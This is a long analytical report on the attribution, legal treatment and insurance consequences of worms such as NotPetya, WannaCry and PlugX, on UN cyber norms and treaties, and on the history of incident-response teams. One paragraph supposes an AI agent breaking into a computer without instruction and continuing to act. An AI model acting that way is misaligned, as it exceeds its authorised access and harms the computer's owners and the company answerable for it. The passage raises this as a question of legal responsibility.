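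But much of the harm came before the response. Slammer had infected nearly all its potential victims before network operators reacted, and Kryptos Logic attributes billions of dollars of damage to the few hours before WannaCry's kill switch was activated. Faster cooperation between governments would have made little difference in either case. Work done before a release, such as installing patches and keeping backups, prevents such losses.

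International cooperation matters more for the machines that stay infected afterwards. France began removing PlugX about three months after Sekoia publicly offered its help, which is quick for a new procedure involving several governments. Most affected countries never took part, which was a larger failure than the delay. A treaty could require governments to respond to such offers, or fund the work in countries that lack the staff, but it would help only if the countries with the most infections joined.

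## Attribution: establishing who released a worm

Defenders can often stop a worm without knowing where it came from. Hutchins stopped WannaCry about seven months before the British and American governments formally blamed North Korean hackers for it, and Sekoia could command PlugX to delete itself regardless of who had made it. Attribution means establishing, and saying, who made or released a piece of malware. Without it, governments can't punish the makers and insurers can't settle some claims.

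### What attribution means

In a 2019 letter to parliament on international law in cyberspace, the Dutch government distinguished technical, political and legal attribution. *National position of the Netherlands (2019)*, published by the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, reproduces the letter.

Technical attribution is a factual investigation into who probably carried out an operation and how certain that conclusion is. Investigators look at the code, the machines that controlled it and the accounts its makers used. Political attribution is a government's decision to blame someone, usually in public, whether or not it plans legal action. Legal attribution assigns an act to a state so that another state can hold it responsible for breaking international law. Criminal courts similarly assign an act to a person when they convict them.

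The standard of proof differs too. An American jury can convict a defendant only if guilt is proved beyond reasonable doubt. Disputes between states have no fixed standard, and the International Court of Justice has accepted several. The Dutch government thinks the proof should be stronger when the accusation or the planned response is more serious. In the talk *Attribution for the purposes of State responsibility*, Theeuwen, a lawyer who worked on Dutch consultations about these rules, gives the example of a genocide case in which the court had to be "fully convinced". She says international law requires no minimum proof for a purely political accusation.

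A state is always legally responsible for what its own army or intelligence agencies do in an official capacity. It is responsible for outside hackers only if it instructed, directed or controlled the operation, or later accepted it as its own. In the Dutch view, funding them isn't enough. If the FBI is right that the Chinese government pays Mustang Panda, the group behind the PlugX worm, that alone would not make China legally responsible for the worm, because someone would also have to show that officials directed the work.

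Technical evidence is often better at identifying code than people. WannaCry and NotPetya both used EternalBlue, an exploit the NSA wrote, but the NSA released neither worm, so anyone who relied only on the exploit's origin would have blamed the wrong government. The logs in Stuxnet led back to five organisations, but all five were victims. Duqu's similarity to Stuxnet suggests that the same people worked on both programs, but it doesn't show who they were.

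### Morris, Stuxnet and WannaCry

Newspapers named Robert Morris within days of his worm's release, and on appeal his lawyers did not dispute that he had released it. By contrast, the public case that the United States and Israel made Stuxnet rests largely on officials who spoke to the reporter David Sanger, and neither government is known to have formally accepted responsibility. These officials may know more than any outside analyst, but they choose what to reveal. Their account of the worm's escape fits the logs poorly, which is a reason to be careful with their other details but not much of a reason to doubt who made the worm, since American officials had little to gain by inventing their own country's part in it.

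On 19 December 2017, 221 days after WannaCry appeared, the British and American governments blamed it on different parties. A British minister said it was "highly likely" that "North Korean actors known as the Lazarus Group" were behind the attack. Tom Bossert, a White House official, blamed North Korea itself. Theeuwen finds it hard to say whether the British had accused a state.

In 2020 the European Union instead sanctioned a company, the North Korean firm Chosun Expo, for supporting and facilitating WannaCry and other attacks. According to the Council of the European Union's published reasons, accounts used in the attacks linked the company to the Lazarus Group. These claims can all be true, but they have different legal consequences. If a company helps hackers, that doesn't by itself make its government responsible.

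Theeuwen notes that no country followed its December statement with countermeasures. These are acts that would normally break international law, such as hacking back, but are allowed under strict conditions against a state that broke it first. A government needs legal attribution to take countermeasures, but not to expel diplomats, which is unfriendly yet always lawful. She wonders whether governments lacked the evidence for countermeasures or had never intended to take any.

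### The accusations over NotPetya

Governments took more than three years to go from blaming Russia's security services to charging named officers.

| Date | Days after the attack | Who acted | Whom they blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2017 | 4 | Ukraine's security service, the SBU | Russian security services |
| 15 February 2018 | 233 | The UK and, hours later, the US | The Russian military |
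| 16 February 2018 | 234 | Australia | Russian state-sponsored actors |
| 30 July 2020 | 1,129 | The European Union | Unit 74455 of Russian military intelligence, the GRU |
| 15 October 2020 | 1,206 | A US grand jury | Six officers of Unit 74455 |

Ukraine was by far the quickest to attribute the attack. In a statement covered in DW's *Ukraine* (2017), the SBU said the same hackers had attacked the country's power grid in December 2016, and cited data obtained with the help of antivirus companies. Fortune's *Ukraine blames Russian security services for recent cyber attack* (2017) reported that a Kremlin spokesman dismissed "unfounded blanket accusations". Later investigations reached much the same conclusion as the SBU, but this is little evidence of how good its four-day inquiry was, because Ukraine would have suspected Russia anyway.

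The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* describes two separate British judgements. The National Cyber Security Centre assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible for NotPetya. Ministers then took account of "the broader context", which they did not explain, and judged that the Russian government was responsible. They also called the release reckless and the worm's design indiscriminate. The White House called the attack the "most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" in a statement that appears in Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). American officials cited NotPetya again later that year at a briefing on new sanctions against Russian hackers, and The American Presidency Project has archived the transcript.

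The European Union created its own sanctions for cyberattacks in May 2019, and EEAS's *EU imposes the first ever sanctions against cyber-attacks* (2020) announced their first use. They allow the EU to freeze assets and ban people from entering. For NotPetya, the EU listed only Unit 74455, a military unit. The practical effect was presumably small, because a unit can't travel and this one probably kept little money in Europe.

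The listing was also legally ambiguous. Unit 74455 belongs to the Russian military, so by the Dutch reasoning Russia is responsible for what it does. But the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2019/797* (2019), which set up the sanctions, specifies that using them does not attribute an attack to a foreign state, and leaves that decision to each member state. Governments must vote unanimously to add to the list, but this arrangement lets them punish a unit without all having to accuse Russia.

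The American indictment is the most specific accusation. Prosecutors allege that four of the six officers, Yuriy Andrienko, Sergey Detistov, Pavel Frolov and Petr Pliskin, developed parts of NotPetya. All six face charges including conspiracy, wire fraud and intentional damage to protected computers. The U.S. Department of Justice thanked Ukraine, several other governments, and companies including Google and Cisco for their help. All the defendants lived in Russia, so a jury may never test the evidence.

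### Why the accusations remain disputed

Russia's embassy in London said the British accusation was "not backed by any evidence", according to TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office’s accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018). The embassy had a point about the British announcement itself, which gave a conclusion and a level of confidence but nothing an outsider could check.

Russia has a stake in this, but an innocent state could also object to secret evidence, because it can't rebut what it hasn't seen. Intelligence agencies make mistakes, and a government may be quicker to believe accusations against a rival. Countries asked to join an accusation have to trust the accuser or investigate for themselves.

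Governments that publicly accuse others say they have no duty to publish their evidence. The Dutch government holds that a state can attribute an operation without disclosing its evidence, though it may have to justify itself later if it takes countermeasures and the matter reaches a court. Governments also have a practical reason for secrecy, because if they identified the attackers by reading their messages, publishing those messages would prompt the attackers to change how they communicate.

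Companies such as ESET had published technical evidence linking NotPetya to a group, often called Sandworm, that they had followed through earlier attacks. Much less is public about what connects Sandworm to Unit 74455, so the secrecy matters more there. In its reasons, the EU says only that the unit has "an active role" in Sandworm's activities and "can be linked" to it. The indictment goes further by naming people and describing what each is alleged to have done. Russia's claim that there was no evidence is therefore weak, but somebody who distrusts Western governments still has to take the important link between Sandworm and the unit on trust.

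Attackers can leave misleading traces, as when NotPetya's makers disguised it as criminal ransomware. The Dutch government points out that attackers can also route an operation through several countries to hide where it began. Altered copies make attribution harder even when no one intends to deceive. WannaCry's original makers probably did not produce its later versions, although they wrote nearly all the code in them.

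When several governments blame the same state for a worm, they may be relying on the same evidence. Bossert said that Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan had seen the American analysis of WannaCry and joined in denouncing North Korea. If they relied mainly on that analysis, a mistake in it would have misled all six governments. Australia gave a somewhat better basis for its statement on NotPetya. Taylor (2018), in *Australian Government attribution of the ‘NotPetya’ cyber incident to Russia*, cited advice from the country's own intelligence agencies as well as consultation with the United States and Britain. Outsiders can't tell how independent the agencies' findings were, which is one argument for the proposals to create an international attribution organisation.

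Attackers may also strike again while a government waits for allies to join an accusation. Britain and the United States took 233 days to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya, and by then the same Russian unit had allegedly attacked the Winter Olympics in South Korea. An earlier accusation might not have prevented that attack. Egloff (2021) writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that governments turned to public attribution partly because few other measures had worked.

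Later evidence that it works any better is mixed. American prosecutors allege that the unit's operations continued until at least October 2019, twenty months after the British and American statements. If so, public blame did not stop the unit. But the operations they list from that period are attempts to break into networks and a campaign that defaced websites in Georgia, nothing as destructive as NotPetya. The unit may have become more cautious, or it may have had other orders. *The Attribution Dividend*, a paper from the German foreign policy institute SWP, finds that sanctions against the main threats are largely exhausted, and recommends coordinating attribution across the EU as part of an effort to make attacks harder and more expensive.

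### Who pays when a state is to blame

Attribution can also determine who bears the losses. NotPetya infected about 10,000 computers at the drug company Merck within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all. Merck had 26 "all risks" property insurance policies, which covered damage to data and software but excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents.

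Merck notified its insurers in July 2017. They first expressly raised the exclusion in March 2018, a month after Britain and the United States had blamed the Russian military. The timing suggests that the public accusations helped the insurers, though they also hired the investigations firm Kroll, which concluded "with high confidence" that people working for Russia had very likely organised the attack. Merck disputed this. Both sides had a financial stake in the attribution, because the exclusion could spare the insurers from paying Merck if Russia was responsible.

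No court decided who was right. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey upheld a ruling that the exclusion did not apply, even if a government had been behind the attack. The insurers argued that "hostile" covered any act of ill will by a state, but the judges said that courts read exclusions narrowly and that this one required military action. They also agreed with the trial judge that insurers knew about cyberattacks by states but had not changed their wording to exclude them.

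Earlier cases mostly supported the judges. In 1974 a federal court refused to apply a war exclusion to an airliner that hijackers had destroyed. Another court did apply one when a military flare drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon and burned it down. The milk plant case weakens part of the reasoning about Merck. The judges stressed that the software company and its customers were civilian businesses, but so was the milk plant, and its loss was excluded because the flare came from a military operation. Whether NotPetya also came from one depends partly on who released it and why, which the judges thought they could leave undecided. They described the attack as outside any armed conflict or military objective, but that is at least debatable if Russian officers released it to weaken Ukraine after the annexation of Crimea.

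The case never reached a final ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) reported that the remaining insurers, who were still disputing about $700 million of coverage, settled in January 2024, just before the New Jersey Supreme Court was due to hear their appeal. The terms are confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). The $1.4 billion in Bloomberg Law's headline is about twice the $670 million that Crosignani and colleagues counted for Merck, so their total for the eight companies may be too low.

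The food company Mondelez had a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich. Elgan (2024), on an IBM blog, reports that other large companies in such disputes also settled, probably for smaller amounts. These settlements did not establish when a worm counts as an act of war.

In August 2022 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, told its insurers that their specialised cyber policies must exclude some losses from state-backed attacks. The exclusion had to cover attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. Each policy also had to include "a robust basis" for the insurer and policyholder to agree on which state was behind an attack, according to a Lloyd's presentation (2022).

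Insurers then wrote several versions, which Turk (2024) sorted into types for the market in *State backed cyber attack wordings*. The strictest excludes every state-backed attack. Another excludes those that are part of a war, but otherwise covers losses in countries that the attack did not seriously impair. If a repeat of NotPetya crippled Ukraine, a factory in New Jersey would have no cover under the strictest wording, and would have cover under the other only if the attack wasn't part of a war. Since the start of 2025, Lloyd's has barred a more generous wording that would have covered the factory whether or not the attack was part of a war, although insurers can still sell that cover separately.

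Under these policies, a court would have to answer the questions that the New Jersey judges left open. Lloyd's hoped that clearer wording would reduce disputes, but Today's General Counsel's *Lloyd’s Bulletin Y5381 Has The Market In A Tizzy* (2022) reports fears that it would cause more, because it is hard to establish whether a state backed an attack. A company with a large claim would have a strong incentive to contest a government's accusation, and the government might refuse to release the evidence that could settle the dispute.

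### When nobody meant it

Many of these legal and insurance rules assume that somebody intended the attack. The EU designed its sanctions for attacks that people carry out "wilfully". The American charges over NotPetya include intentional damage, and the ruling against Morris required an intentional break-in. One part of Merck's insurance, which covered business losses from computer failures, applied only to a "malicious act" directed at the company.

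Suppose a government agency tests a worm on a closed network and the worm escapes by accident. Investigators could examine the code and trace the spread just as they would after an attack. Their job might be easier, because the agency would have had less reason to plant false clues and might admit what happened. Another government could publicly accuse it of carelessness. But EU sanctions would fit the case badly, and so would criminal charges that require intent.

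The law between states is more flexible about intent. According to Theeuwen, a state commits a wrongful act when its action or failure to act breaks one of its international obligations. This definition doesn't require intent, but some obligations do. In the Dutch account, unlawful intervention means trying to force another state to change its behaviour, which has to be intentional. A breach of sovereignty may not require such an aim, but governments disagree about whether sovereignty is a binding rule of its own. A state could therefore be responsible for an accident, but only if the accident broke a rule that covers unintended harm.

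PlugX is a different case because people released it deliberately but later could not control it. If it infected a computer in 2024, nobody had chosen that victim or could order the worm to stop. It still seems right to hold its makers responsible, since they built and released a program that spreads by itself, but identifying them would not have removed it from any infected computer.

The Dutch government describes a remedy that doesn't depend on finding the worm's maker. If someone attacks the Netherlands through servers in another country, the Dutch government may ask that country to shut them down, whether or not a state is behind the attack. Not every government accepts that countries have a legal duty to do so. The remedy would also be difficult to apply to PlugX, which ran on ordinary people's computers all over the world.

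An AI agent that broke into a computer without being told to would combine the two problems. Investigators might trace it to the company that ran it and find no one who intended the break-in, while the agent continued to act. Governments could still hold the company responsible for running the agent carelessly or failing to stop it, but they would need rules that don't depend on finding someone who intended the harm.

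## The UN norms and the law that apply to self-spreading malware

Most of the international rules that might apply to a worm concern deliberate harm. Some come from treaties and customary law older than the internet, so lawyers have to work out how they apply to software. Others are voluntary norms for cyberspace. Twenty countries, including Russia and the United States, agreed on eleven of these norms in 2015, two years before NotPetya spread. Governments still disagree about whether they need a new treaty.

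### Treaties, customary law and norms

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. Customary law develops when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, and it can bind even a state that has signed no treaty. In UN negotiations on cyberspace, a norm is an agreed statement of how states should behave that is not legally binding.

The difference matters most after a state breaks a rule, because the victim can respond with countermeasures, such as hacking back, only if the rule was binding law. If it was only a norm, the victim is limited to steps that were already lawful, such as a protest.

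Customary law is hard to establish for cyber operations because states carry them out in secret and seldom explain what they think the law allows. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 states that have published their positions, less than a fifth of the UN's members. The others may agree with those positions, disagree with them, or lack the lawyers to write their own.

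### From expert groups to a permanent forum

The UN has discussed the security of computer networks since 1998. For most of that time, small groups of government experts held the discussions, and each group could publish conclusions only if every member agreed. The first group produced only a procedural report in 2005, according to *GGE recommendations on international law and norms of responsible State behavior* (2019), a compilation by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The 2013 group agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do with computers, but left open how it applies.

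The next group set out the eleven norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). The General Assembly then called by consensus on all UN members to be guided by that report. The following group ended on 23 June 2017, four days before NotPetya, without agreeing on a report. The United States wanted the report to state how self-defence, countermeasures and the law of armed conflict apply to cyber operations. Cuba objected that this would help turn cyberspace into a battlefield.

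In 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival bodies, an expert group proposed by the United States and a working group proposed by Russia and open to all UN members. Both reached agreement in 2021. The experts, now from 25 countries, added no norms but explained the existing ones in detail in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021). A second working group then met until July 2025. Its main achievement was agreeing on a successor, the Global Mechanism. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* describes it as the UN's first permanent forum on the subject.

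The Global Mechanism has spent much of its first year on procedure. Its opening meeting, in March 2026, ended without agreement on an agenda or on who would lead its two specialist groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and the other on helping countries protect it (Digital Watch, *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*). At the first full session, from 20 to 24 July, governments adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027, and the chair confirmed the groups' leaders. UNIDIR's summary of the session, *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, reports that governments also discussed ransomware, criminal groups that work for states, and AI that finds vulnerabilities automatically. The specialist groups are due to meet for the first time on 7 December.

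Any state can block a decision in the Global Mechanism, and one state's objection can keep out an outside organisation. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* reports that governments blocked 50 of the first 92 applicants without having to give reasons. Many of these were network operators and researchers. Outsiders like these have often stopped worms, as Marcus Hutchins did with WannaCry and Sekoia's researchers tried to do with PlugX.

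### Applying the norms to NotPetya

If Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, as Ukraine, Britain and the United States say, the norm on critical infrastructure seems the most relevant. Under it, a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs the use and operation" of such infrastructure. Each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical, but the 2021 group's examples include health care, energy, finance and transport. NotPetya disabled hospital computers and port terminals.

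However, this norm covers only activity that is contrary to a state's "obligations under international law". An accuser must therefore show that the attack was already illegal, so the norm emphasises an existing prohibition and does not add a new one. This was deliberate, as both expert groups wrote that norms do not seek to prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows.

The word "intentionally" is ambiguous here, much as it was in Robert Morris's appeal. If it applies to both damaging and impairing, the norm probably covers the harm in Ukraine but may not cover the Pennsylvania hospitals, which the attackers may not have meant to hit. If it applies only to damaging, the norm covers the hospitals too, because the worm impaired their services, whether or not anyone intended it. The 2021 group repeated the wording without settling the question.

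Under another norm, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. This adds little to the case against Russia if Russia's own officers released the worm. It applies more naturally to Ukraine, because the attackers distributed NotPetya through a Ukrainian company's update system. But there is no sign that Ukraine's government knew, and the 2021 group did not expect states to monitor everything on their networks.

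The territory norm is more useful against slow worms. The 2021 group explained that a state that learns of such an act should take reasonable steps to end it, and can ask for help if it lacks the means. Sekoia hoped governments would do something similar about PlugX, but only ten went through with removals. A government that did nothing could argue that the norm covers only internationally wrongful acts, and that nobody has shown an abandoned worm still counts as one.

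The norm on vulnerabilities is more awkward for the United States. Under it, states should encourage people to report flaws responsibly and share information about remedies. The NSA kept EternalBlue, an exploit that NotPetya later used, secret for well over a year after American officials accepted this norm. But "encourage" does not clearly require a state to report the flaws its own agencies find, and the 2021 group suggested only that states consider having policies for handling them. The United States could therefore keep EternalBlue secret without violating the norm's wording.

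States should also try to keep the supply chain secure, stop malicious tools from spreading and prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions". The backdoor that attackers put in M.E.Doc, the Ukrainian tax program, fits that last phrase well. The same norm applies to the NSA's loss of EternalBlue, although a state that tried to protect its tools and failed has arguably complied.

One UN norm says that a state should not harm another country's emergency response teams, which do the kind of work that the United States created CERT to do after the Morris worm. No public evidence shows that NotPetya's makers targeted Ukraine's team, but they gave the worm no way to recognise and spare a response team. The norm concerns "activity to harm" these teams, so it probably does not cover an attacker who hits one by chance.

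Under the norm on weighing information, victims and their allies should consider the wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the extent of the damage before blaming anyone. Ukraine accused Russia much sooner than Britain did, but the timing doesn't show how carefully either weighed the evidence. Elsewhere in their reports, both expert groups wrote that accusations against states "should be substantiated", but they did not say whether a state has to publish its evidence. Russia can therefore cite this passage when it complains about secret evidence, and Britain can answer that it substantiated the charge privately.

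### The ban on force and the law of armed conflict

The UN Charter prohibits member states from using force against other states. The best-known attempt to apply this to a worm is the *Tallinn Manual* of 2013, which a group of legal experts wrote at the invitation of the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited centre. It does not represent any government's official views. The experts reasoned that an operation that injures people or damages objects is a use of force, and agreed that Stuxnet was one because it damaged Iran's centrifuges. They disagreed about whether it was also an "armed attack", the more serious category that would have allowed Iran to respond with force in self-defence.

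That conclusion depends on how much Stuxnet damaged the centrifuges, which is still uncertain. If it delayed Iran's programme mostly by making engineers distrust working equipment, the case for calling it a use of force is weaker, because the experts based their reasoning on physical damage.

NotPetya is harder to classify because it cost about $10 billion but mainly damaged data. The Dutch government said in its 2019 letter to parliament that it could not rule out treating an operation with very serious economic effects as a use of force. In 2025 the EU, Britain, Australia and others wanted the UN working group to say that a cyber operation may be a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of other operations that count as force. According to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*, this sentence was removed from the final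 report at the request of Russia, Cuba, Iran and others.

During an armed conflict, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, also protects civilians by prohibiting indiscriminate attacks. It binds both Russia and Ukraine. An attack is indiscriminate if the attackers do not aim it at a specific military target, or if they use a weapon that they cannot aim at one or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. A worm that destroys data on any machine it reaches seems to be a clear example. Stuxnet would have been easier to defend if its makers had used it against a military target in a war, because its payload acted only on one particular set of machinery.

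A lawyer applying this ban to NotPetya would first have to show that the attack was part of an armed conflict, because this body of law applies only in armed conflict, as the 2021 expert group noted. The White House linked the worm to Russia's involvement in "the ongoing conflict" in Ukraine. Fighting continued in eastern Ukraine at the time, so this view seems stronger than that of the judges in the Merck insurance case, who saw no armed conflict.

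The lawyer would also have to show that the worm was an "attack" in the legal sense, which requires violence. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought that disabling a computer could count as damage if physical parts had to be replaced. These experts disagreed about whether having to reinstall the operating system was enough. Maersk had to do that on 49,000 machines. On the narrower view, even a worm that shut down a country's businesses might not be an attack, so the ban on indiscriminate attacks would not apply.

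### The cybercrime conventions

Two treaties deal with hacking as a crime. The Council of Europe drew up the Budapest Convention of 2001, which has around 80 members, including the United States but not Russia. Members must make it a crime to break into computers, damage data or seriously disrupt a system, and must help one another investigate. The UN Convention against Cybercrime contains similar offences.

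Both conventions require these acts to be intentional. Each country defines intent in its own law, and some, including Germany, count a person who foresees harm and accepts it as acting intentionally. A prosecutor there might be able to prove intent for the damage abroad even if NotPetya's makers only expected it and did not care. But the accused officers live in Russia, and both conventions let a country refuse to extradite its own citizens, although it may then have to consider prosecuting them itself.

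The UN convention is not yet in force. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Propp (2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that 96 countries had signed it but only three had ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect (*The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). The United States has not signed. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’*, Russia started the process but got a narrower treaty than it wanted and plans to ratify it with reservations.

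Governments are discussing additions to the UN Cybercrime Convention and will meet in January to consider negotiating a protocol. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Russian draft that covers extremism, public disorder and offences involving historical content. Even its catch-all clause for other harmful acts committed through computers covers only intentional ones. China's proposal comes closer to a rule against carelessness, because it could make companies liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. But it is aimed at advertising, technical support and payment firms, and would do little about someone who tests a worm carelessly. Britain and Norway want proof of a gap in existing law before anyone adds offences.

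### If a worm escapes by accident

Consider again a government agency whose worm escapes from a closed test network, and suppose that the worm spreads abroad.

| Rule | Is it binding? | Would it cover the accident? |
|---|---|---|
| Norm on critical infrastructure | No | Perhaps, if impairing services need not be intentional and the release broke some other law |
| Norm on territory | No | Only after the state learns of the escape, and only if the spread is an internationally wrongful act |
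| Ban on the use of force | Yes, on all states | Unsettled, because lawyers disagree about whether force has to be deliberate |
| Law of armed conflict | Yes, during an armed conflict | Partly, because armies must take care to spare civilians in their operations |
| Cybercrime conventions | Yes, on countries that join, once in force | No, because the main offences require intent |

In peacetime, the victims would have a weak case under all of these. They might do better by arguing that the worm breached their sovereignty, if a court accepted respect for sovereignty as a binding rule in itself.

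A state might also be responsible for what it did after the escape. UNIDIR's *Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2023) explains that the norm on territory derives from a legal principle called due diligence. The International Court of Justice applied it in a 1949 case about two British warships that had struck mines in Albanian waters. Nobody proved that Albania had laid the mines, but the court held it responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning. By analogy, a government that knows its worm has escaped and keeps quiet could be responsible for harm that a warning would have prevented, even if it was not to blame for the escape.

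It is uncertain whether courts would extend that principle to software, and none of the eleven norms expressly requires a warning. A government could still give one by using the UN's directory of officials to contact about serious cyber incidents. It might hesitate, though, because a warning would reveal that it had been developing the worm.

### The dispute over a treaty

Russia has long wanted a binding treaty on what it calls international information security. With Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria, it has submitted a concept for one to the UN. Its delegation again argued for binding agreements at the July 2026 session, according to a Russian association's account on namib.online, *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

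The simplest argument for a treaty is that a state can ignore a voluntary norm without breaking the law. Iran, Cuba and China, which support a treaty, have also resisted statements that the law of armed conflict applies to cyberspace, partly because they fear that rules for cyber warfare would make it seem acceptable. A treaty could instead ban certain operations. Zimbabwe has argued for a comprehensive agreement that would set out the applicable rules in one place.

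The United States and its allies answer that the law already applies and that states should carry out what they have agreed before negotiating anything new. NotPetya gives this view some support. If Russia released it, Russia disregarded commitments it had accepted two years earlier and probably also broke binding law, so another prohibition might not have stopped the attack. In 2025 the United States opposed a separate UN group on international law because some countries had said they would use it to seek new binding obligations.

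Western governments also distrust what Russia means by information security. Russia's proposals for the cybercrime convention cover what people say online as well as hacking, and a broader treaty could give governments an excuse for censorship. Compliance would also be hard to check, since no international body has the power to inspect a state's malware.

Russia and its allies say that existing rules are inadequate, but they helped remove a sentence that would have made the rule on the use of force clearer. The United States and its allies say that existing law is sufficient, but few states have explained how they interpret it, and lawyers disagree about whether wiping tens of thousands of computers counts as an attack. A narrow treaty could settle that question and require warnings after an accident without regulating speech, but neither side has made such a treaty its priority.

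The working group's final report did not rule out future binding obligations, so the disagreement now continues in the Global Mechanism. The Mechanism is unlikely to produce a treaty soon because any state can block a decision.

Supporters of the norms say they are useful even though nobody can enforce them. Russia and the United States both accepted the 2015 text, so other governments can judge Russia by a standard it helped write. In April 2018 the EU's governments condemned WannaCry and NotPetya in a statement that also urged states to follow the UN norms. A year later they created their sanctions for cyberattacks. Norms are also quicker to agree on than treaties. The 2015 group finished its work in under a year, whereas the cybercrime convention needs 37 more ratifications to take effect two years after its adoption.

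Governments didn't need the UN norms to accuse Russia or freeze its officers' assets. The norms gave them a common language, which may have made it easier to act together, but the countries that accused Russia over NotPetya in February 2018 were close allies and might have done so anyway. A better sign that the norms work would be a government using them to criticise an ally. The White House statement on NotPetya did not mention that the worm used an American exploit.

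## Why no international body controls malware

States that give up nuclear or chemical weapons accept international inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear sites and a similar organisation checks chemical plants, but no such agency exists for malware. A control body for worms would need at least one of three powers: to inspect what governments are building, to require reports when a worm gets out, or to order a response, such as disconnecting or cleaning infected machines.

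Several organisations deal with malware across borders, but none of them has these powers.

| Organisation or network | What it does | Closest it comes to control |
|---|---|---|
| CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University | Takes reports of incidents and publishes warnings | Asks software makers to fix flaws |
| FIRST, a network of response teams | Puts teams in touch with one another | Can refuse a team membership |
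| Police contacts under the Budapest Convention | Exchange evidence about computer crime | Members must help one another, with exceptions |
| UN directory of contact points | Lists officials to contact in an emergency | None, because taking part is voluntary |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Manages radio frequencies and technical standards | Has binding rules for radio, but not for malware |

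The police network has the firmest legal basis, since members of the convention must keep a contact on duty around the clock. But these members owe this help to one another, and no organisation can order them to stop an outbreak. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a study by the research organisation RAND, adds that many states still lack the laws and skills to collect digital evidence.

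### How CERT and its successors grew

Six days after the Morris worm appeared, about 50 people met to review the response and recommended a permanent crisis centre. On 29 November 1988 an intruder entered a computer on the US military's network. Officials cut that network off from the research network and tried to explain the disconnection as a test, which contributed to two days of rumour. According to Spafford, it took this further break-in to get the US defence research agency to found such a centre, CERT.

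*Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) draws on interviews with early members of response teams and describes CERT's modest beginning. The agency had only a handshake agreement with the Carnegie Mellon institute that housed CERT. CERT received its first call on 6 December, the day it was announced, and had four part-time staff by the end of the week. Georgia Killcrece, an administrative assistant, offered to help with the calls and later became a leader in setting up teams elsewhere. CERT's main task was to be a trusted contact at any hour. It had no authority over the people who called, and its founders expected other networks to set up their own teams.

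These teams soon needed a way to work together. In 1989 a worm called WANK spread through a separate network, DECnet. Researchers at different sites analysed it independently, and small errors in their analyses kept them from realising they all had the same worm. The following year CERT and ten other teams formed the group that became FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. Nine of the eleven teams belonged to the US government.

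A new team could join FIRST if a member nominated it and two-thirds of the steering committee agreed. This rule favored people who already knew one another. Barbara Fraser of CERT met the founder of a German team at a conference in Amsterdam in July 1993 and again a month later in St. Louis, and soon vouched for his team. Teams further away had fewer chances to meet members, since FIRST held no annual meeting in the Asia-Pacific region until 1999. In 1996, 42 of its 59 members were American. Teams from Japan and Korea joined in 1998, the first South American teams in 2002 and the first African teams in 2010.

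Dependence on the United States sometimes had the same effect as formal authority. In 1992 hackers attacked American and European government sites through computers at three Australian universities. NASA subsidised Australia's connection to the network, so the universities could have lost research funding if they had failed to stop the attacks. The universities stopped the attacks and then founded a national team, even though the Australian government refused to pay for it.

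The network's limits became obvious in March 1999, when the Melissa virus spread by email faster than any virus before it. FIRST needed almost four days to collect reports from its members and summarise what was happening worldwide. Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, the founder whose team Fraser had vouched for, recalled that "most of the global map was blank". That June, he and Moira West-Brown of CERT called for a global response system, but they doubted that any single organisation could win every nation's trust. They wanted teams of different sizes to coordinate instead.

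Europe had already tried a central service, EuroCERT, which began in 1997 as a pilot project to pass information between national teams. Some teams found it too "top-down" and felt it competed with them, and the teams disagreed about whether it should handle incidents or only relay messages. It closed in September 1999, when its funding was about to run out. The countries involved were on good terms and the teams had no secret weapons to protect, so a worldwide body with real powers would presumably meet much more resistance.

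A more modest service called Trusted Introducer replaced EuroCERT. From 2000 it checked whether teams followed agreed practices, and by 2006 it had accredited 48 of them. Don Stikvoort, who helped to found it, considers such checks a precondition for trust, which people still have to build in person. The organisers of a two-day training course for European teams added a social event on the last evening because participants wanted more time to get to know one another.

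Some tools did work worldwide. Encryption software let teams that had never met confirm who had sent a message. A common format for incident reports was less successful because it had so many options that partners first had to agree on how to fill it in.

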